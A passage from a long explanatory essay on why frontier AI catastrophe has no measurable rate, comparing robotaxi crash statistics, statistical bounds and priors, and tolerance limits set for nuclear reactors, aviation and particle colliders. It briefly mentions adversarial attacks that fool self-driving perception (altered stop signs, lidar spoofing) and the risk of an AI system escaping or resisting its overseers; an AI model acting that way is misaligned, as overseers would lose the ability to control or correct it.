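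Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million in the table, but it still publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough in its cities to detect a significant difference. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark, because Waymo counts crashes that involve its cars. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues implies a human rate of about 22 fatal crash involvements per billion miles in robotaxi areas, or about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo would need no more than one for the difference to be significant under the usual two-sided test.

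Waymo says it compares its rate with the human rate only after calculating that the data might reveal a significant difference. The result depends on how safe the cars really are. If Waymo's true rate were half the human rate, its cars would have had three fatal crashes on average, and the chance of one or none would be only 20%. If the true rate were a fifth of the human rate, the chance would rise to 66%. Researchers usually want at least 80% before they run a test, so waiting makes sense. Setting the rule in advance also makes it harder for the company to publish on a date when its record happens to look good.

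In the meantime, Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse. Leaving them out would make a car look safer if its crashes killed people instead of injuring them. But the combined figure is a poor measure of deaths, because only about six of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers would be fatal. A fleet could have six fatal crashes, as many as expected from human drivers, and still report a 90% reduction if it avoided every other serious crash.

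Waymo counts three crashes in this category, and some or all of them may have been fatal. Even three fatal crashes against an expected six would look like an improvement, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

### Evidence before the miles exist

Developers have to decide whether to release a car long before they have this much driving data. They usually justify a release with a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the draft UN rules as emphasising safety cases over a single performance figure.

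Waymo, which has the longest published driverless record, uses its safety case, not its crash comparison with human drivers, to decide whether a car is "safe enough" to deploy. The safety case breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence. Waymo uses the human rate mainly after release, to check whether the decision was a good one.

The European regulation also requires manufacturers to test ordinary traffic situations, critical situations and failures of the system itself, and the approval authority checks their work with its own tests. Some tests include assumptions about human drivers. When an automated car turns into a road, for example, the rules assume that an approaching driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and should not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. Without waiting for a crash, a tester can measure whether the car leaves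 enough room.

Developers can also replay old crashes in simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Reconstructing fatal crashes provides useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare to study on the road, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had. Suppose a city has ten fatal crashes a year with human drivers. Robotaxis might prevent nine of them but cause nine new ones in situations that people handle easily. The reconstruction would show a 90% success rate, even though the city would still have ten fatal crashes a year.

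A test also needs a standard for what a good driver could have avoided. Waymo's **NIEON** model ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict") provides one by specifying how quickly a sober, attentive driver would respond to a danger and what they would do. A simulation then shows whether that driver would still crash. The Department for Transport suggests that such an "ideal human driver" may resemble the careful and competent driver under some definitions.

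The result can depend heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, and the driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in one second stops after about 26 metres, but one who takes 1.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 14 miles per hour. A half-second difference in the assumed reaction time determines whether the collision counts as a failure or as one a good driver couldn't have avoided.

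To turn a modelled driver into a death rate, an analyst would need to know how often each situation arises, how likely it is to end in a crash, and how likely the crash is to kill someone, then multiply the three and add up the results across all situations. Traffic data can supply some of the frequencies, but the calculation can't include situations that nobody has thought of.

### Hazards with no human rate

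Most human errors are independent. A driver who falls asleep in Phoenix does not make a driver in Atlanta more likely to do the same. But all the cars in a robotaxi fleet may run the same software, so one fault or cyberattack could affect every car at once.

Chen, Chu and colleagues list software errors and attacks on perception systems among the risks that differ in kind from those of human drivers. Their paper is a broad review with little new evidence about how common these risks are, but it describes how researchers got an image-recognition model to read a stop sign as a speed limit by making small changes to the sign. Others used cheap laser equipment to make a car's lidar, its laser-based distance sensor, detect objects that were not there. An attack that works on one car should also work on others with the same sensors and software.

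An ordinary software error can be just as unlike human driving. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her about six seconds before the collision, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never produced a workable plan to avoid her. A human driver might not have seen her in time, but one who had watched her for six seconds would almost certainly have recognized what she was. Any other car with that software would have had the same defect.

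None of these cases involved a whole fleet failing at once. They show how a shared failure could start, but they don't help estimate how often one would happen.

Mileage would not help much either. Suppose a fleet drives 5 billion miles a year and once a decade receives a faulty update that kills 500 people in a day. Averaged over the decade, that is one death per 100 million miles, close to the American human rate. But in nine years out of ten, the fleet would have no deaths from this cause. An analyst who applied the rule of three to one of those years would get an upper bound of 0.06 deaths per 100 million miles, about a seventeenth of the true average.

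Treating each mile as an independent trial is a mistake when one fault can affect every car. The exposure unit should then be something like a year of operating the fleet, or a software release. Six years without a fleet-wide failure would give an upper bound of 3/6 failures per year, or one every two years, and the bound would be the same whether the fleet had driven a million miles or 30 billion. Human driving has no corresponding rate, because drivers don't share software updates that could make them all fail at once.

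According to Chen, Chu and colleagues, Koopman and Wagner argued in 2017 that existing car safety standards were unsuitable for machine-learning systems because the standards assumed predictable behaviour. They proposed defining the conditions in which a car may operate, searching for unusual situations and continuing to monitor the car after release. The European and UN rules now include much of this. The European regulation also requires protection against unauthorised access and controls on software updates, and a car must be able to detect its own faults and bring itself to a safe stop. None of these requirements specifies a maximum probability or refers to human drivers. The draft British principles leave cyber resilience to other parts of the regulatory system.

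Testing one car at a time can still miss a fleet-wide hazard. A safe stop is a sensible response to a fault in a single car, but thousands of cars stopping in the same minute could block ambulances and fire engines. Finding that problem requires analysing the fleet as a system. Targets for automated driving therefore already combine measured human rates with hazard analysis and models, even though human crash statistics cover trillions of miles.

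## Why frontier AI catastrophe has no usable rate

Regulators can limit catastrophic aircraft failures per flight hour because aviation has "empirical data and well-understood failure modes", as the Frontier Model Forum put it in a 2025 brief. The Forum argues that such limits are much harder to set for frontier AI because nobody has historical data, models may fail in unprecedented ways, and the effects depend on interactions between people and technology that are difficult to model. It allows that research could solve these problems, and thinks risk thresholds could offer a more direct basis for decisions once robust estimation methods exist.

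Other writers think the gap is a difference in kind. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) calls the probability of some catastrophic AI harms "unknown and unquantifiable" and argues that it makes little sense to call them risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues from probability theory, which assigns numbers to events that people can specify and that do not overlap. A drug regulator can name liver damage as a possible harm and then find out how often a given dose causes it, but nobody can do this for an AI harm that nobody has imagined.

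*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how their systems might fail, but that there is no bounded list of failures for a general-purpose model working in an open-ended environment.

These are good objections to any estimate that adds up the probabilities of listed scenarios, because the total will omit whatever the analysts did not think of. They are weaker objections to having a rate at all, because an event such as "a frontier model materially contributes to an incident that kills more than 50 people" can be defined without listing its causes. Human crash rates include deaths from causes that no traffic engineer ever listed, because the police count a death whatever led to it. A measured rate for AI would also cover unimagined causes,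 provided they kept occurring about as often as before, but there is nothing yet to measure.

### Four years without a catastrophe

Nearly four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, without a frontier AI catastrophe. By the rule of three, four years without one rule out only rates above 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 53%.

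The table shows the probability of four years without a catastrophe at different levels of annual risk, treating each year as an independent trial. The last column gives the number of catastrophe-free years needed to rule out a higher risk with 95% confidence.

| Annual probability of catastrophe | Chance of four clean years | Clean years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6% | 4.3 |
| 1 in 10 | 66% | 28 |
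| 1 in 100 | 96% | 298 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.96% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9996% | about 3 million |

Suppose someone thinks the annual probability of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Four years without a catastrophe should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only 60%. If the two possibilities were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, their confidence in the lower figure would rise to only 50.01%.

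Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that an unbroken record will continue. If something has happened m times in a row, the probability that it will happen again is (m + 1)/(m + 2) (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). By the rule, four safe years give a 5/6 probability of a fifth safe year, and so a 17% chance of catastrophe next year.

The 17% comes from the rule's starting assumption and the short record, not from evidence specific to AI. The rule assumes that every annual probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, so it begins with a 50% chance of disaster, and four years are too few to lower that very far. It would give the same chance of a mass-casualty disaster at a library that opened four years ago. Zabell notes that Venn, Keynes and many others ridiculed the rule.

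The answer depends almost entirely on the starting assumption, or prior. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* includes a variant that uses the Jeffreys prior, another common way to represent ignorance, and gives 10% instead of 17%. An analyst whose prior was equivalent to one catastrophe in 10,000 imagined years would add the four real years and get 1 in 10,004.

Statisticians disagree about how to estimate the rate of an event that could happen but hasn't yet. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which gives the example of a fatal accident at an airline that has never had one, recommends putting all the available information into the prior, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that conclusions from a record with no failures are "seriously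 sensitive" to the prior. It works from partial beliefs that an assessor can defend, such as 80% confidence that a failure rate is below some value.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the annual probability of an AI catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, and has no view on how the other 20% is spread across higher probabilities. On the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief, four years without a catastrophe raise the assessor's confidence that the probability is below 1 in 10 from 80% to 86%. The assessor's confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 stays at 80%.

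The advice to be candid suits an airline because other airlines' records can supply the prior. For frontier AI, people disagree about the prior itself, and a conservative calculation at least shows how little the data have contributed.

Published probabilities of AI catastrophe can easily be mistaken for measurements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between AI companies, uses a 75% probability of catastrophe during an 18-month period of very rapid AI progress. The figure falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper describes them as scenario inputs, not estimates. Such inputs are legitimate for studying how companies might behave, but a regulator cannot use them to judge how dangerous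 an AI model is.

### Counting something other than years

A robotaxi fleet accumulates hours quickly because many cars drive at once. AI developers could try something similar by counting units that accumulate faster than calendar years, such as training runs, model-years (one model in service for a year), deployments (one organisation's use of a model in a product) or queries.

The next table applies the rule of three to an invented industry that has had no catastrophes. Each bound is 3 divided by the past exposure, multiplied by next year's exposure.

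| Exposure unit | Past four years | Next year | Upper bound on catastrophes next year | Chance of at least one at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 53% |
| Training runs | 40 | 16 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Model-years | 60 | 40 | 2.0 | 86% |
| Deployments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 95% |
| Queries | 40 trillion | 81 trillion | 6.1 | 99.8% |

Switching to a more plentiful unit, such as queries, doesn't help. Forty trillion queries without a catastrophe would give an upper bound of only 7.5 catastrophes per hundred trillion queries, but the industry expects to handle 81 trillion next year, so the bound would still allow about six catastrophes that year. The faster the number of units grows, the less we can infer about the coming year from a past without catastrophes.

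Large mileages help with cars because the limit is per mile or per hour. People broadly accept that a city with twice as much driving will have more crashes. It is hard to imagine a legislature accepting twice as many mass-casualty events because people sent twice as many queries, so a limit on AI catastrophe would probably have to be per year.

Queries also make poor independent trials. Most involve nothing dangerous, and all queries to one model run on the same trained system. Robotaxi fleets have the same problem because their cars share software.

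The appropriate unit depends on how the harm comes about. For deliberate misuse, it makes sense to count attempts to cause harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for cyberattacks, starting with the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. If a model acquires a dangerous tendency during training, every copy has it, so the training run is a better unit. In either case, counting customer queries would miss some of the exposure because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them.

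Laplace's rule gives different probabilities depending on the unit of time. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that an analyst can apply it to seconds as easily as to years, and Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* explains that the resulting inconsistency is worst when there is little evidence. With no record, the rule gives a 50% chance of the event in the first year if the analyst counts in years and 99.7% if in days. After four years without the event, the chance for the next year is 17% if the analyst counts in years and 20% if in days, so for AI the choice between days and years now matters less than the choice of prior.

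A standards body could choose one unit by convention, which would at least make developers' figures comparable. But only a record of actual catastrophes could show which unit their number varies with.

### A hazard that changes with each model

All these calculations assume that the danger per year, or per query, stays the same. Jackson and colleagues list rapid improvements in AI's ability to write software, find security flaws, manipulate people and carry out multi-step plans without help. They warn that continued improvement can suddenly change the probabilities of harm.

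Suppose the annual rate of catastrophe doubles every year. If the rate in the first year was r, the expected number of catastrophes over four years was r + 2r + 4r + 8r, or 15r. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 3 on that total, so r is at most 0.2. Next year's rate, 16r, could therefore be as high as 3.2 catastrophes.

Waiting longer would not bring that bound below 3 if the hazard keeps doubling every year, because next year's hazard would always be slightly larger than the hazard from all earlier years combined. More years without a catastrophe would show that the early models were safe, but they would hardly change the bound for the newest model.

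The danger could also rise in steps as models gain new abilities. A model that cannot help a novice make a pathogen adds nothing to that risk, so years of use without an incident are no evidence about the risk from a successor with that ability.

It is therefore unclear when to start counting catastrophe-free years. *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* discusses a similar problem in forecasting human-level AI, where one framework treats each year as a trial that might succeed. A critic objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial". If the count should start only when a model could first have contributed materially to mass death, the relevant record is shorter than four years and might be close to zero.

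Software updates create the same difficulty for automated vehicles, but engineers have more evidence to draw on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites several papers, co-written by Strigini, on using safe operation before a change as evidence about the system after it. One of them relies on prior confidence that the software is free of faults. A car company may have some grounds for such confidence, because the new version drives on the same roads and the engineers meant it to crash less. An AI developer has weaker grounds, because it usually wants a new model to do things the old one could not.

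The new model may also have better safeguards, in which case a rate based on past years would overstate its risk. But a record with no catastrophes can't show whether the safeguards are improving faster than the dangerous capabilities.

### Choosing a class of comparable cases

An analyst without a record for frontier AI might borrow a rate from something similar. A frontier model is software, and very few software releases have contributed to 50 deaths in one incident. It is also a powerful technology with military uses, like the atomic bomb, which killed tens of thousands of people within a month of its first test. An analyst who compared AI with software would conclude that catastrophe was extremely unlikely, while one who compared it with atomic weapons might expect a catastrophe soon.

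This is the **reference-class problem**. The same event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which one the analyst uses. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects both the definition of probability as a frequency and other accounts of probability that are informative enough to guide action. He proposed treating every probability as conditional, so that a man has one chance of dying this year given that he smokes and another given that he runs marathons. The two numbers no longer contradict each other, but Hájek conceded that people still need to know which one to rely on.

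Crash researchers also have to choose a reference class, but they have data on enough crashes to see that location and road type affect the crash rate. If there were no crashes, every subdivision of the data would have a count of zero, and they couldn't tell which differences mattered.

Analysts can argue about whether a frontier AI model resembles a search engine more than a weapon, but they have no outcomes to test the comparison against. More experience with AI would narrow the choice of comparison but not settle it, because any new model will differ in some way from the cases on record.

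### No incumbent does the same job

A robotaxi replaces a human driver on the same trip, but a frontier model takes over some of the work of programmers, doctors, lawyers and search engines. Each of these makes different kinds of errors, measured in different units, if anyone measures them at all. Adding up those errors would not give the expected number of catastrophes in a world where people did the same work without AI.

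For a particular use of a model, the people or system it replaces may provide a good baseline. A hospital could compare a model that sorts emergency patients with the nurses who did it before. The hospital would learn whether the model makes more mistakes, but not whether someone elsewhere could use the same model to attack a power grid.

The comparison also fails because the harms arise differently. Human drivers kill people mostly by driving badly, so a machine that drives better should kill fewer. Some AI catastrophes would require the model to perform well, for example by giving an attacker accurate advice on making a weapon. In that case, it would not be reassuring that the model makes fewer mistakes than human experts.

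The European GAMAB principle compares a new system with the existing state of the art, but frontier AI as a whole has no single existing system to compare with, because a model does such a wide range of things. More data about AI would not supply one. Automated driving has a smaller version of the same problem, because fleet-wide failures have no human counterpart.

### Survivors and extinction

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so every living observer will find a history without human extinction, whether the danger was high or low. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate such dangers when they rely on the historical record.

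Their simplest model has a catastrophe with probability P over some past period, and a probability Q that humanity survives it. For people who know that they exist, the probability that the catastrophe happened is:

P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the answer is about 0.09, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would infer from their own past. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and the three researchers conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly cause extinction. They list AI among man-made dangers, but they mainly analyze natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

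Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survivors can still use the observed frequency of catastrophes to estimate the true rate. Suppose supervolcanic eruptions usually end all life. Survivors will probably have had fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, so their history looks too safe. But surviving for many generations is also evidence that eruptions are rare, because few worlds with frequent eruptions last that long. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out in his model, making the observed frequency a good guide. In his view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have been around to see any other evidence.

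Thomas's argument is stronger, at least for a simple chance process like the one in the model. But the disagreement matters very little for frontier AI. Even if Thomas is right, four years without extinction show only that the rate of AI-caused extinction is probably below 0.75 a year, and if Ćirković and colleagues are right, those years provide no evidence about the rate.

The problem doesn't arise for most harms that AI laws and company frameworks define as catastrophic. After an attack that killed 50 people, or even 50,000, plenty of people would survive to count it. Q would be practically 1, and the formula would return P unchanged.

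In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the bias by using the ages of habitable planets to estimate how often cosmic disasters destroy them. The resulting bound does not apply to AI, because it covers only dangers unrelated to human activity.

### Cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control

The lack of a rate is least serious for cyberattacks. Criminals attacked computer systems long before frontier models existed. Murray and colleagues begin their cyber risk models with a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI, and they chose cybersecurity for their most extensive tests partly because it is relatively easy to quantify.

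Even this baseline is much weaker than police crash data. Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI was involved. As attackers adopt AI, recent attacks carried out without it will also become harder to find. Most attacks do far less than a billion dollars of damage, so an analyst would still have to estimate what fraction could become catastrophes.

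There are fewer biological attacks to count. Murray and colleagues observe that the absence of such attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the realised risk. That bound also covers AI-assisted attacks, since they are a subset of all attacks. If no biological attack had killed thousands in 50 years, the rule of three would limit the rate to 0.06 a year, well below the 0.75 from four years of frontier AI. But 0.06 is 600 times a tolerance of one in 10,000, and most of those 50 years came before any model could have helped an attacker.

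There is no long pre-AI record from which to estimate a rate of loss of control, in which an AI system escapes or resists the people responsible for it. Ziosi and colleagues cite the lack of relevant historical data as an obstacle to measuring this risk. Smaller incidents may serve as precursors, but existing AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports.

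## Choosing a tolerable number without a record of the accident

Nuclear engineers proposed numerical limits on reactor accidents before they had a method for estimating how often such accidents would happen. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it released. In 1973 the staff of the American regulator suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. A way to estimate such frequencies for the most common type of reactor arrived only in 1975, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history of the American limits. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors.)

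These early proposals don't refute the claim that nobody can choose a tolerance without a reference rate, because a proposed number also needs a justification that people outside the industry could accept. The existing justifications are based on the other risks people face, the limits in other industries, or the benefits of the activity.

### The American nuclear safety goals

The NRC began work on its limits in 1980, the year after about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. No accident at an American nuclear plant had killed a member of the public, so the commission had no death rate to start from. It started from a principle instead, that a plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. After a proposal in 1982 and a trial version in 1983, it adopted two numerical goals in 1986:

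- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

In round figures for the time, 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore come to:

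accidents: 5 × 10^-4 × 0.001 = 5 × 10^-7 per year, or one in 2 million

cancer: 2 × 10^-3 × 0.001 = 2 × 10^-6 per year, or one in 500,000

The accident goal applies to people within a mile of the site. If 2,000 people lived there, a plant exactly at the limit would kill one resident every thousand years on average.

Both goals use measured rates of car crashes, falls and ordinary cancers, so setting them didn't require a count of deaths from reactor accidents. The 0.1% is the commission's judgement of what "no significant additional risk" means, and it could have defended 1% or 0.01% in the same terms. American statistics also count most fatal drug overdoses as accidents, so tying the limit to other accidental deaths means that a rise in overdoses would allow reactors to be slightly more dangerous.

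The commission wanted a further limit that depended less on predicting how many people an accident would kill, because those predictions were especially uncertain. In 1982 it proposed that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. That figure remains a subsidiary goal for core damage. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, had proposed the same number in 1981, reasoning that the whole industry should have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island only about once in several decades. With 250 reactors, one in 10,000 per reactor-year works out at one every 40 years.

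The core-melt limit is 200 times as high as the accident goal. A reactor that melts its core as often as the limit allows can therefore meet the accident goal only if a melt has less than one chance in 200 of promptly killing an average person nearby. The containment building, the distance to the nearest houses and the evacuation plan have to keep the chance that low. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had wanted separate limits on prevention and mitigation because it thought nobody could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than one in 10,000 reactor-years, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures.

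The nuclear case has two features that frontier AI lacks, and the first is a competitor. The commission also said that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the advisory committee had proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity, with a goal of fewer than two. But the two 0.1% goals aren't based on a comparison with coal, so a legislature could use them for a technology with no competitor.

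The 1983 goals also left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, covering only accidents and normal operation. The commission omitted sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The argument for 0.1% doesn't depend on the cause of death, so it applies equally to deliberate attacks, which account for many of the AI catastrophes that governments worry about.

The goals were also less binding than a legal limit because the NRC set them in a policy statement rather than a regulation. The statement still shaped the guidance the NRC uses when it considers requiring changes at existing plants.

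### The aviation limit

The aviation limit, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, does come from an accident record. Regulators looked back at past flights and found about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. A new design ought to do no worse, so its systems should cause at most one serious accident in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 separate failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

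10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The first two numbers are measurements, but the figure of 100 conditions is an assumption that regulators openly called arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, its systems would cause ten times as many accidents as intended.

Dividing a tolerance for AI catastrophe in this way requires knowing roughly how many routes to catastrophe there are. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a similar division for AI systems in general. They split a system's expected harm among its data, hardware and models, and set a risk budget for each. They call the split operational because the three parts interact. But a rule for dividing a budget can't determine how large the budget should be.

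A regulator can limit the total risk without dividing it among hazards. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90. A total limit on the risk of AI catastrophe would also cover routes that nobody had listed, at least in principle.

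### Colliders and the end of the world

Physicists have had to consider a catastrophe that had never happened and would kill everyone. In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

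Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. If these collisions often made killer strangelets, astronomers would see stars being destroyed. Dar and colleagues used the absence of such events to calculate that the collider had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth over its ten-year life, and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound".

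Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether that bound was small enough to be reassuring without the theory. With 6 billion people alive, it allowed an expected 120 deaths:

2 × 10^-8 × 6 × 10^9 = 120

Kent argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people, because people are generally averse to risk and the harm to society grows at least in proportion to the number of deaths. The bound allowed 120 expected deaths, and nobody would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. The bound was therefore not low enough, although the true risk could well have been zero. A separate bound from Busza and colleagues allowed 60,000 expected deaths on its most cautious assumptions.

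Risk analysts routinely multiply probabilities by consequences. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but anyone who rejects this calculation needs another way to distinguish a 2 in 100 million chance of one death from the same chance of 6 billion deaths.

Kent then looked for a limit that would be consistent with existing policy. British guidance on radioactive waste treated a risk of about one in a million per year as the level to aim for, and the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent took five deaths as typical and scaled the limit to the whole population:

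10^-6 × 5 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^-15 per year

The limit becomes stricter if future people count. If Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for the next billion years, each living 100 years, its destruction would mean the loss of 10^17 lives. That is 10 million times the living population, which lowers the limit to 10^-22 per year. Kent called the calculation crude and conceded that people disagree about whether the loss of future generations should count in this way.

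Kent also considered it partly fair to object that these figures ignore the benefits of research. An experiment's benefits can justify a risk, but they don't make it negligible, as the physicists had claimed it was. In reply to the complaint that such strict limits would stop all progress, Kent suggested that further theory and cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered the bounds considerably.

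The episode is good evidence for choosing a limit in advance. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the remark after Kent criticised it, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent attributed the remark to confusion rather than bad faith. But the laboratory had no limit to check the remark against, and the same people were assessing the risk and deciding how much of it was tolerable.

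An earlier number has even less basis. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who worked on the question, thought Compton had made the figure up. The calculations on atmospheric ignition did not include a probability.

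### Natural extinction as a yardstick

Some people who discussed collider policy favoured an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Kent allowed for the possibility that humanity would survive the impact, and estimated the risk of extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year.

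Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the length of time humans have survived to limit the extinction rate from all natural dangers combined, including asteroids. The calculation works like the rule of three, with years of survival in place of miles without a death. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be one in a million if the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 per year, and one in ten if it were 1 in 87,000. The researchers conclude that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 per year.

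They used four models to check whether the survivorship bias that Ćirković and colleagues described affects these results. In the simplest model, where intelligent observers appear through a single chance event, the bias weakened the bounds by less than a factor of two. It was larger in models with several steps or a rising chance of observers, and could become severe if observers almost never appeared early. They considered the extreme case, in which observers always take the same time to appear, implausible.

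The bounds are evidence about natural risks, and the researchers say these offer no guarantee about dangers our ancestors did not face. The bounds are also a poor basis for setting a tolerable risk. The true natural rate could be hundreds of times lower than 1 in 870,000, so a developer who used that figure as a limit could add hundreds of times the natural risk while claiming only to match it. With 8 billion people alive, that limit would permit about 9,200 expected deaths a year.

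Even an exact natural rate would not justify imposing an equal risk on top of it. Kent pointed out that although everyone dies of something, an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that those deaths were few compared with all the others. Asteroid strikes are also partly avoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect asteroids. If a natural risk is worth spending money to reduce, we can hardly use it to argue that an artificial risk of the same size is too small to matter.

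The NRC's method avoids part of this problem because it allows only a small fraction of the existing risk. If the natural extinction rate were one in a billion, 0.1% of it would be one in a trillion. But the commission had reliable figures for accidents and cancer. For the natural extinction rate we have only an upper bound, and a thousandth of that bound might still be more than the whole natural risk.

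### One person's risk and everybody's

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many now set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. A legislature might reasonably apply that limit to each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe.

The result depends on how many people a single event kills. Suppose that everyone in the world is equally likely to be among the victims. A person's risk is then the frequency of the event multiplied by the share of the population that it kills. For an event with K deaths in a population of 8 billion, the limit is:

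maximum frequency = 10^-6 × (8 × 10^9) ÷ K = 8,000 ÷ K per year

The next table compares this with Kent's method, which keeps the expected number of deaths at five in a million per year however many people are exposed.

| Deaths in one event | Individual limit of one in a million | Kent's method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 160 events a year | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 | 8 events a year | once in 200 million years |
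| 1 million | once in 125 years | once in 200 billion years |
| 8 billion | once in a million years | once in 1.6 quadrillion years |

An individual limit works for a nuclear plant because only a few thousand people live beside it. Applied to the whole world, a limit of one in a million per year would allow about three events a week on the scale of California's definition of a catastrophe, which is absurd. The limit also does not distinguish between people dying separately and dying together. It would allow either separate accidents that kill about 8,000 people every year or a one-in-a-million annual chance of a single catastrophe that kills everyone, which amounts to a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction over a century.

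Kent's method errs in the other direction. The British guidance limited the risk to each person near a waste site, but it didn't limit total deaths across the country, let alone the world. Britain would presumably have allowed a second site on the same terms, which would double the expected deaths. People generally accept more total deaths from an activity when more people take part in it and benefit from it, as they do with driving. Kent's figures are better suited to an experiment whose benefits are mostly knowledge than to a technology that billions of people might use.

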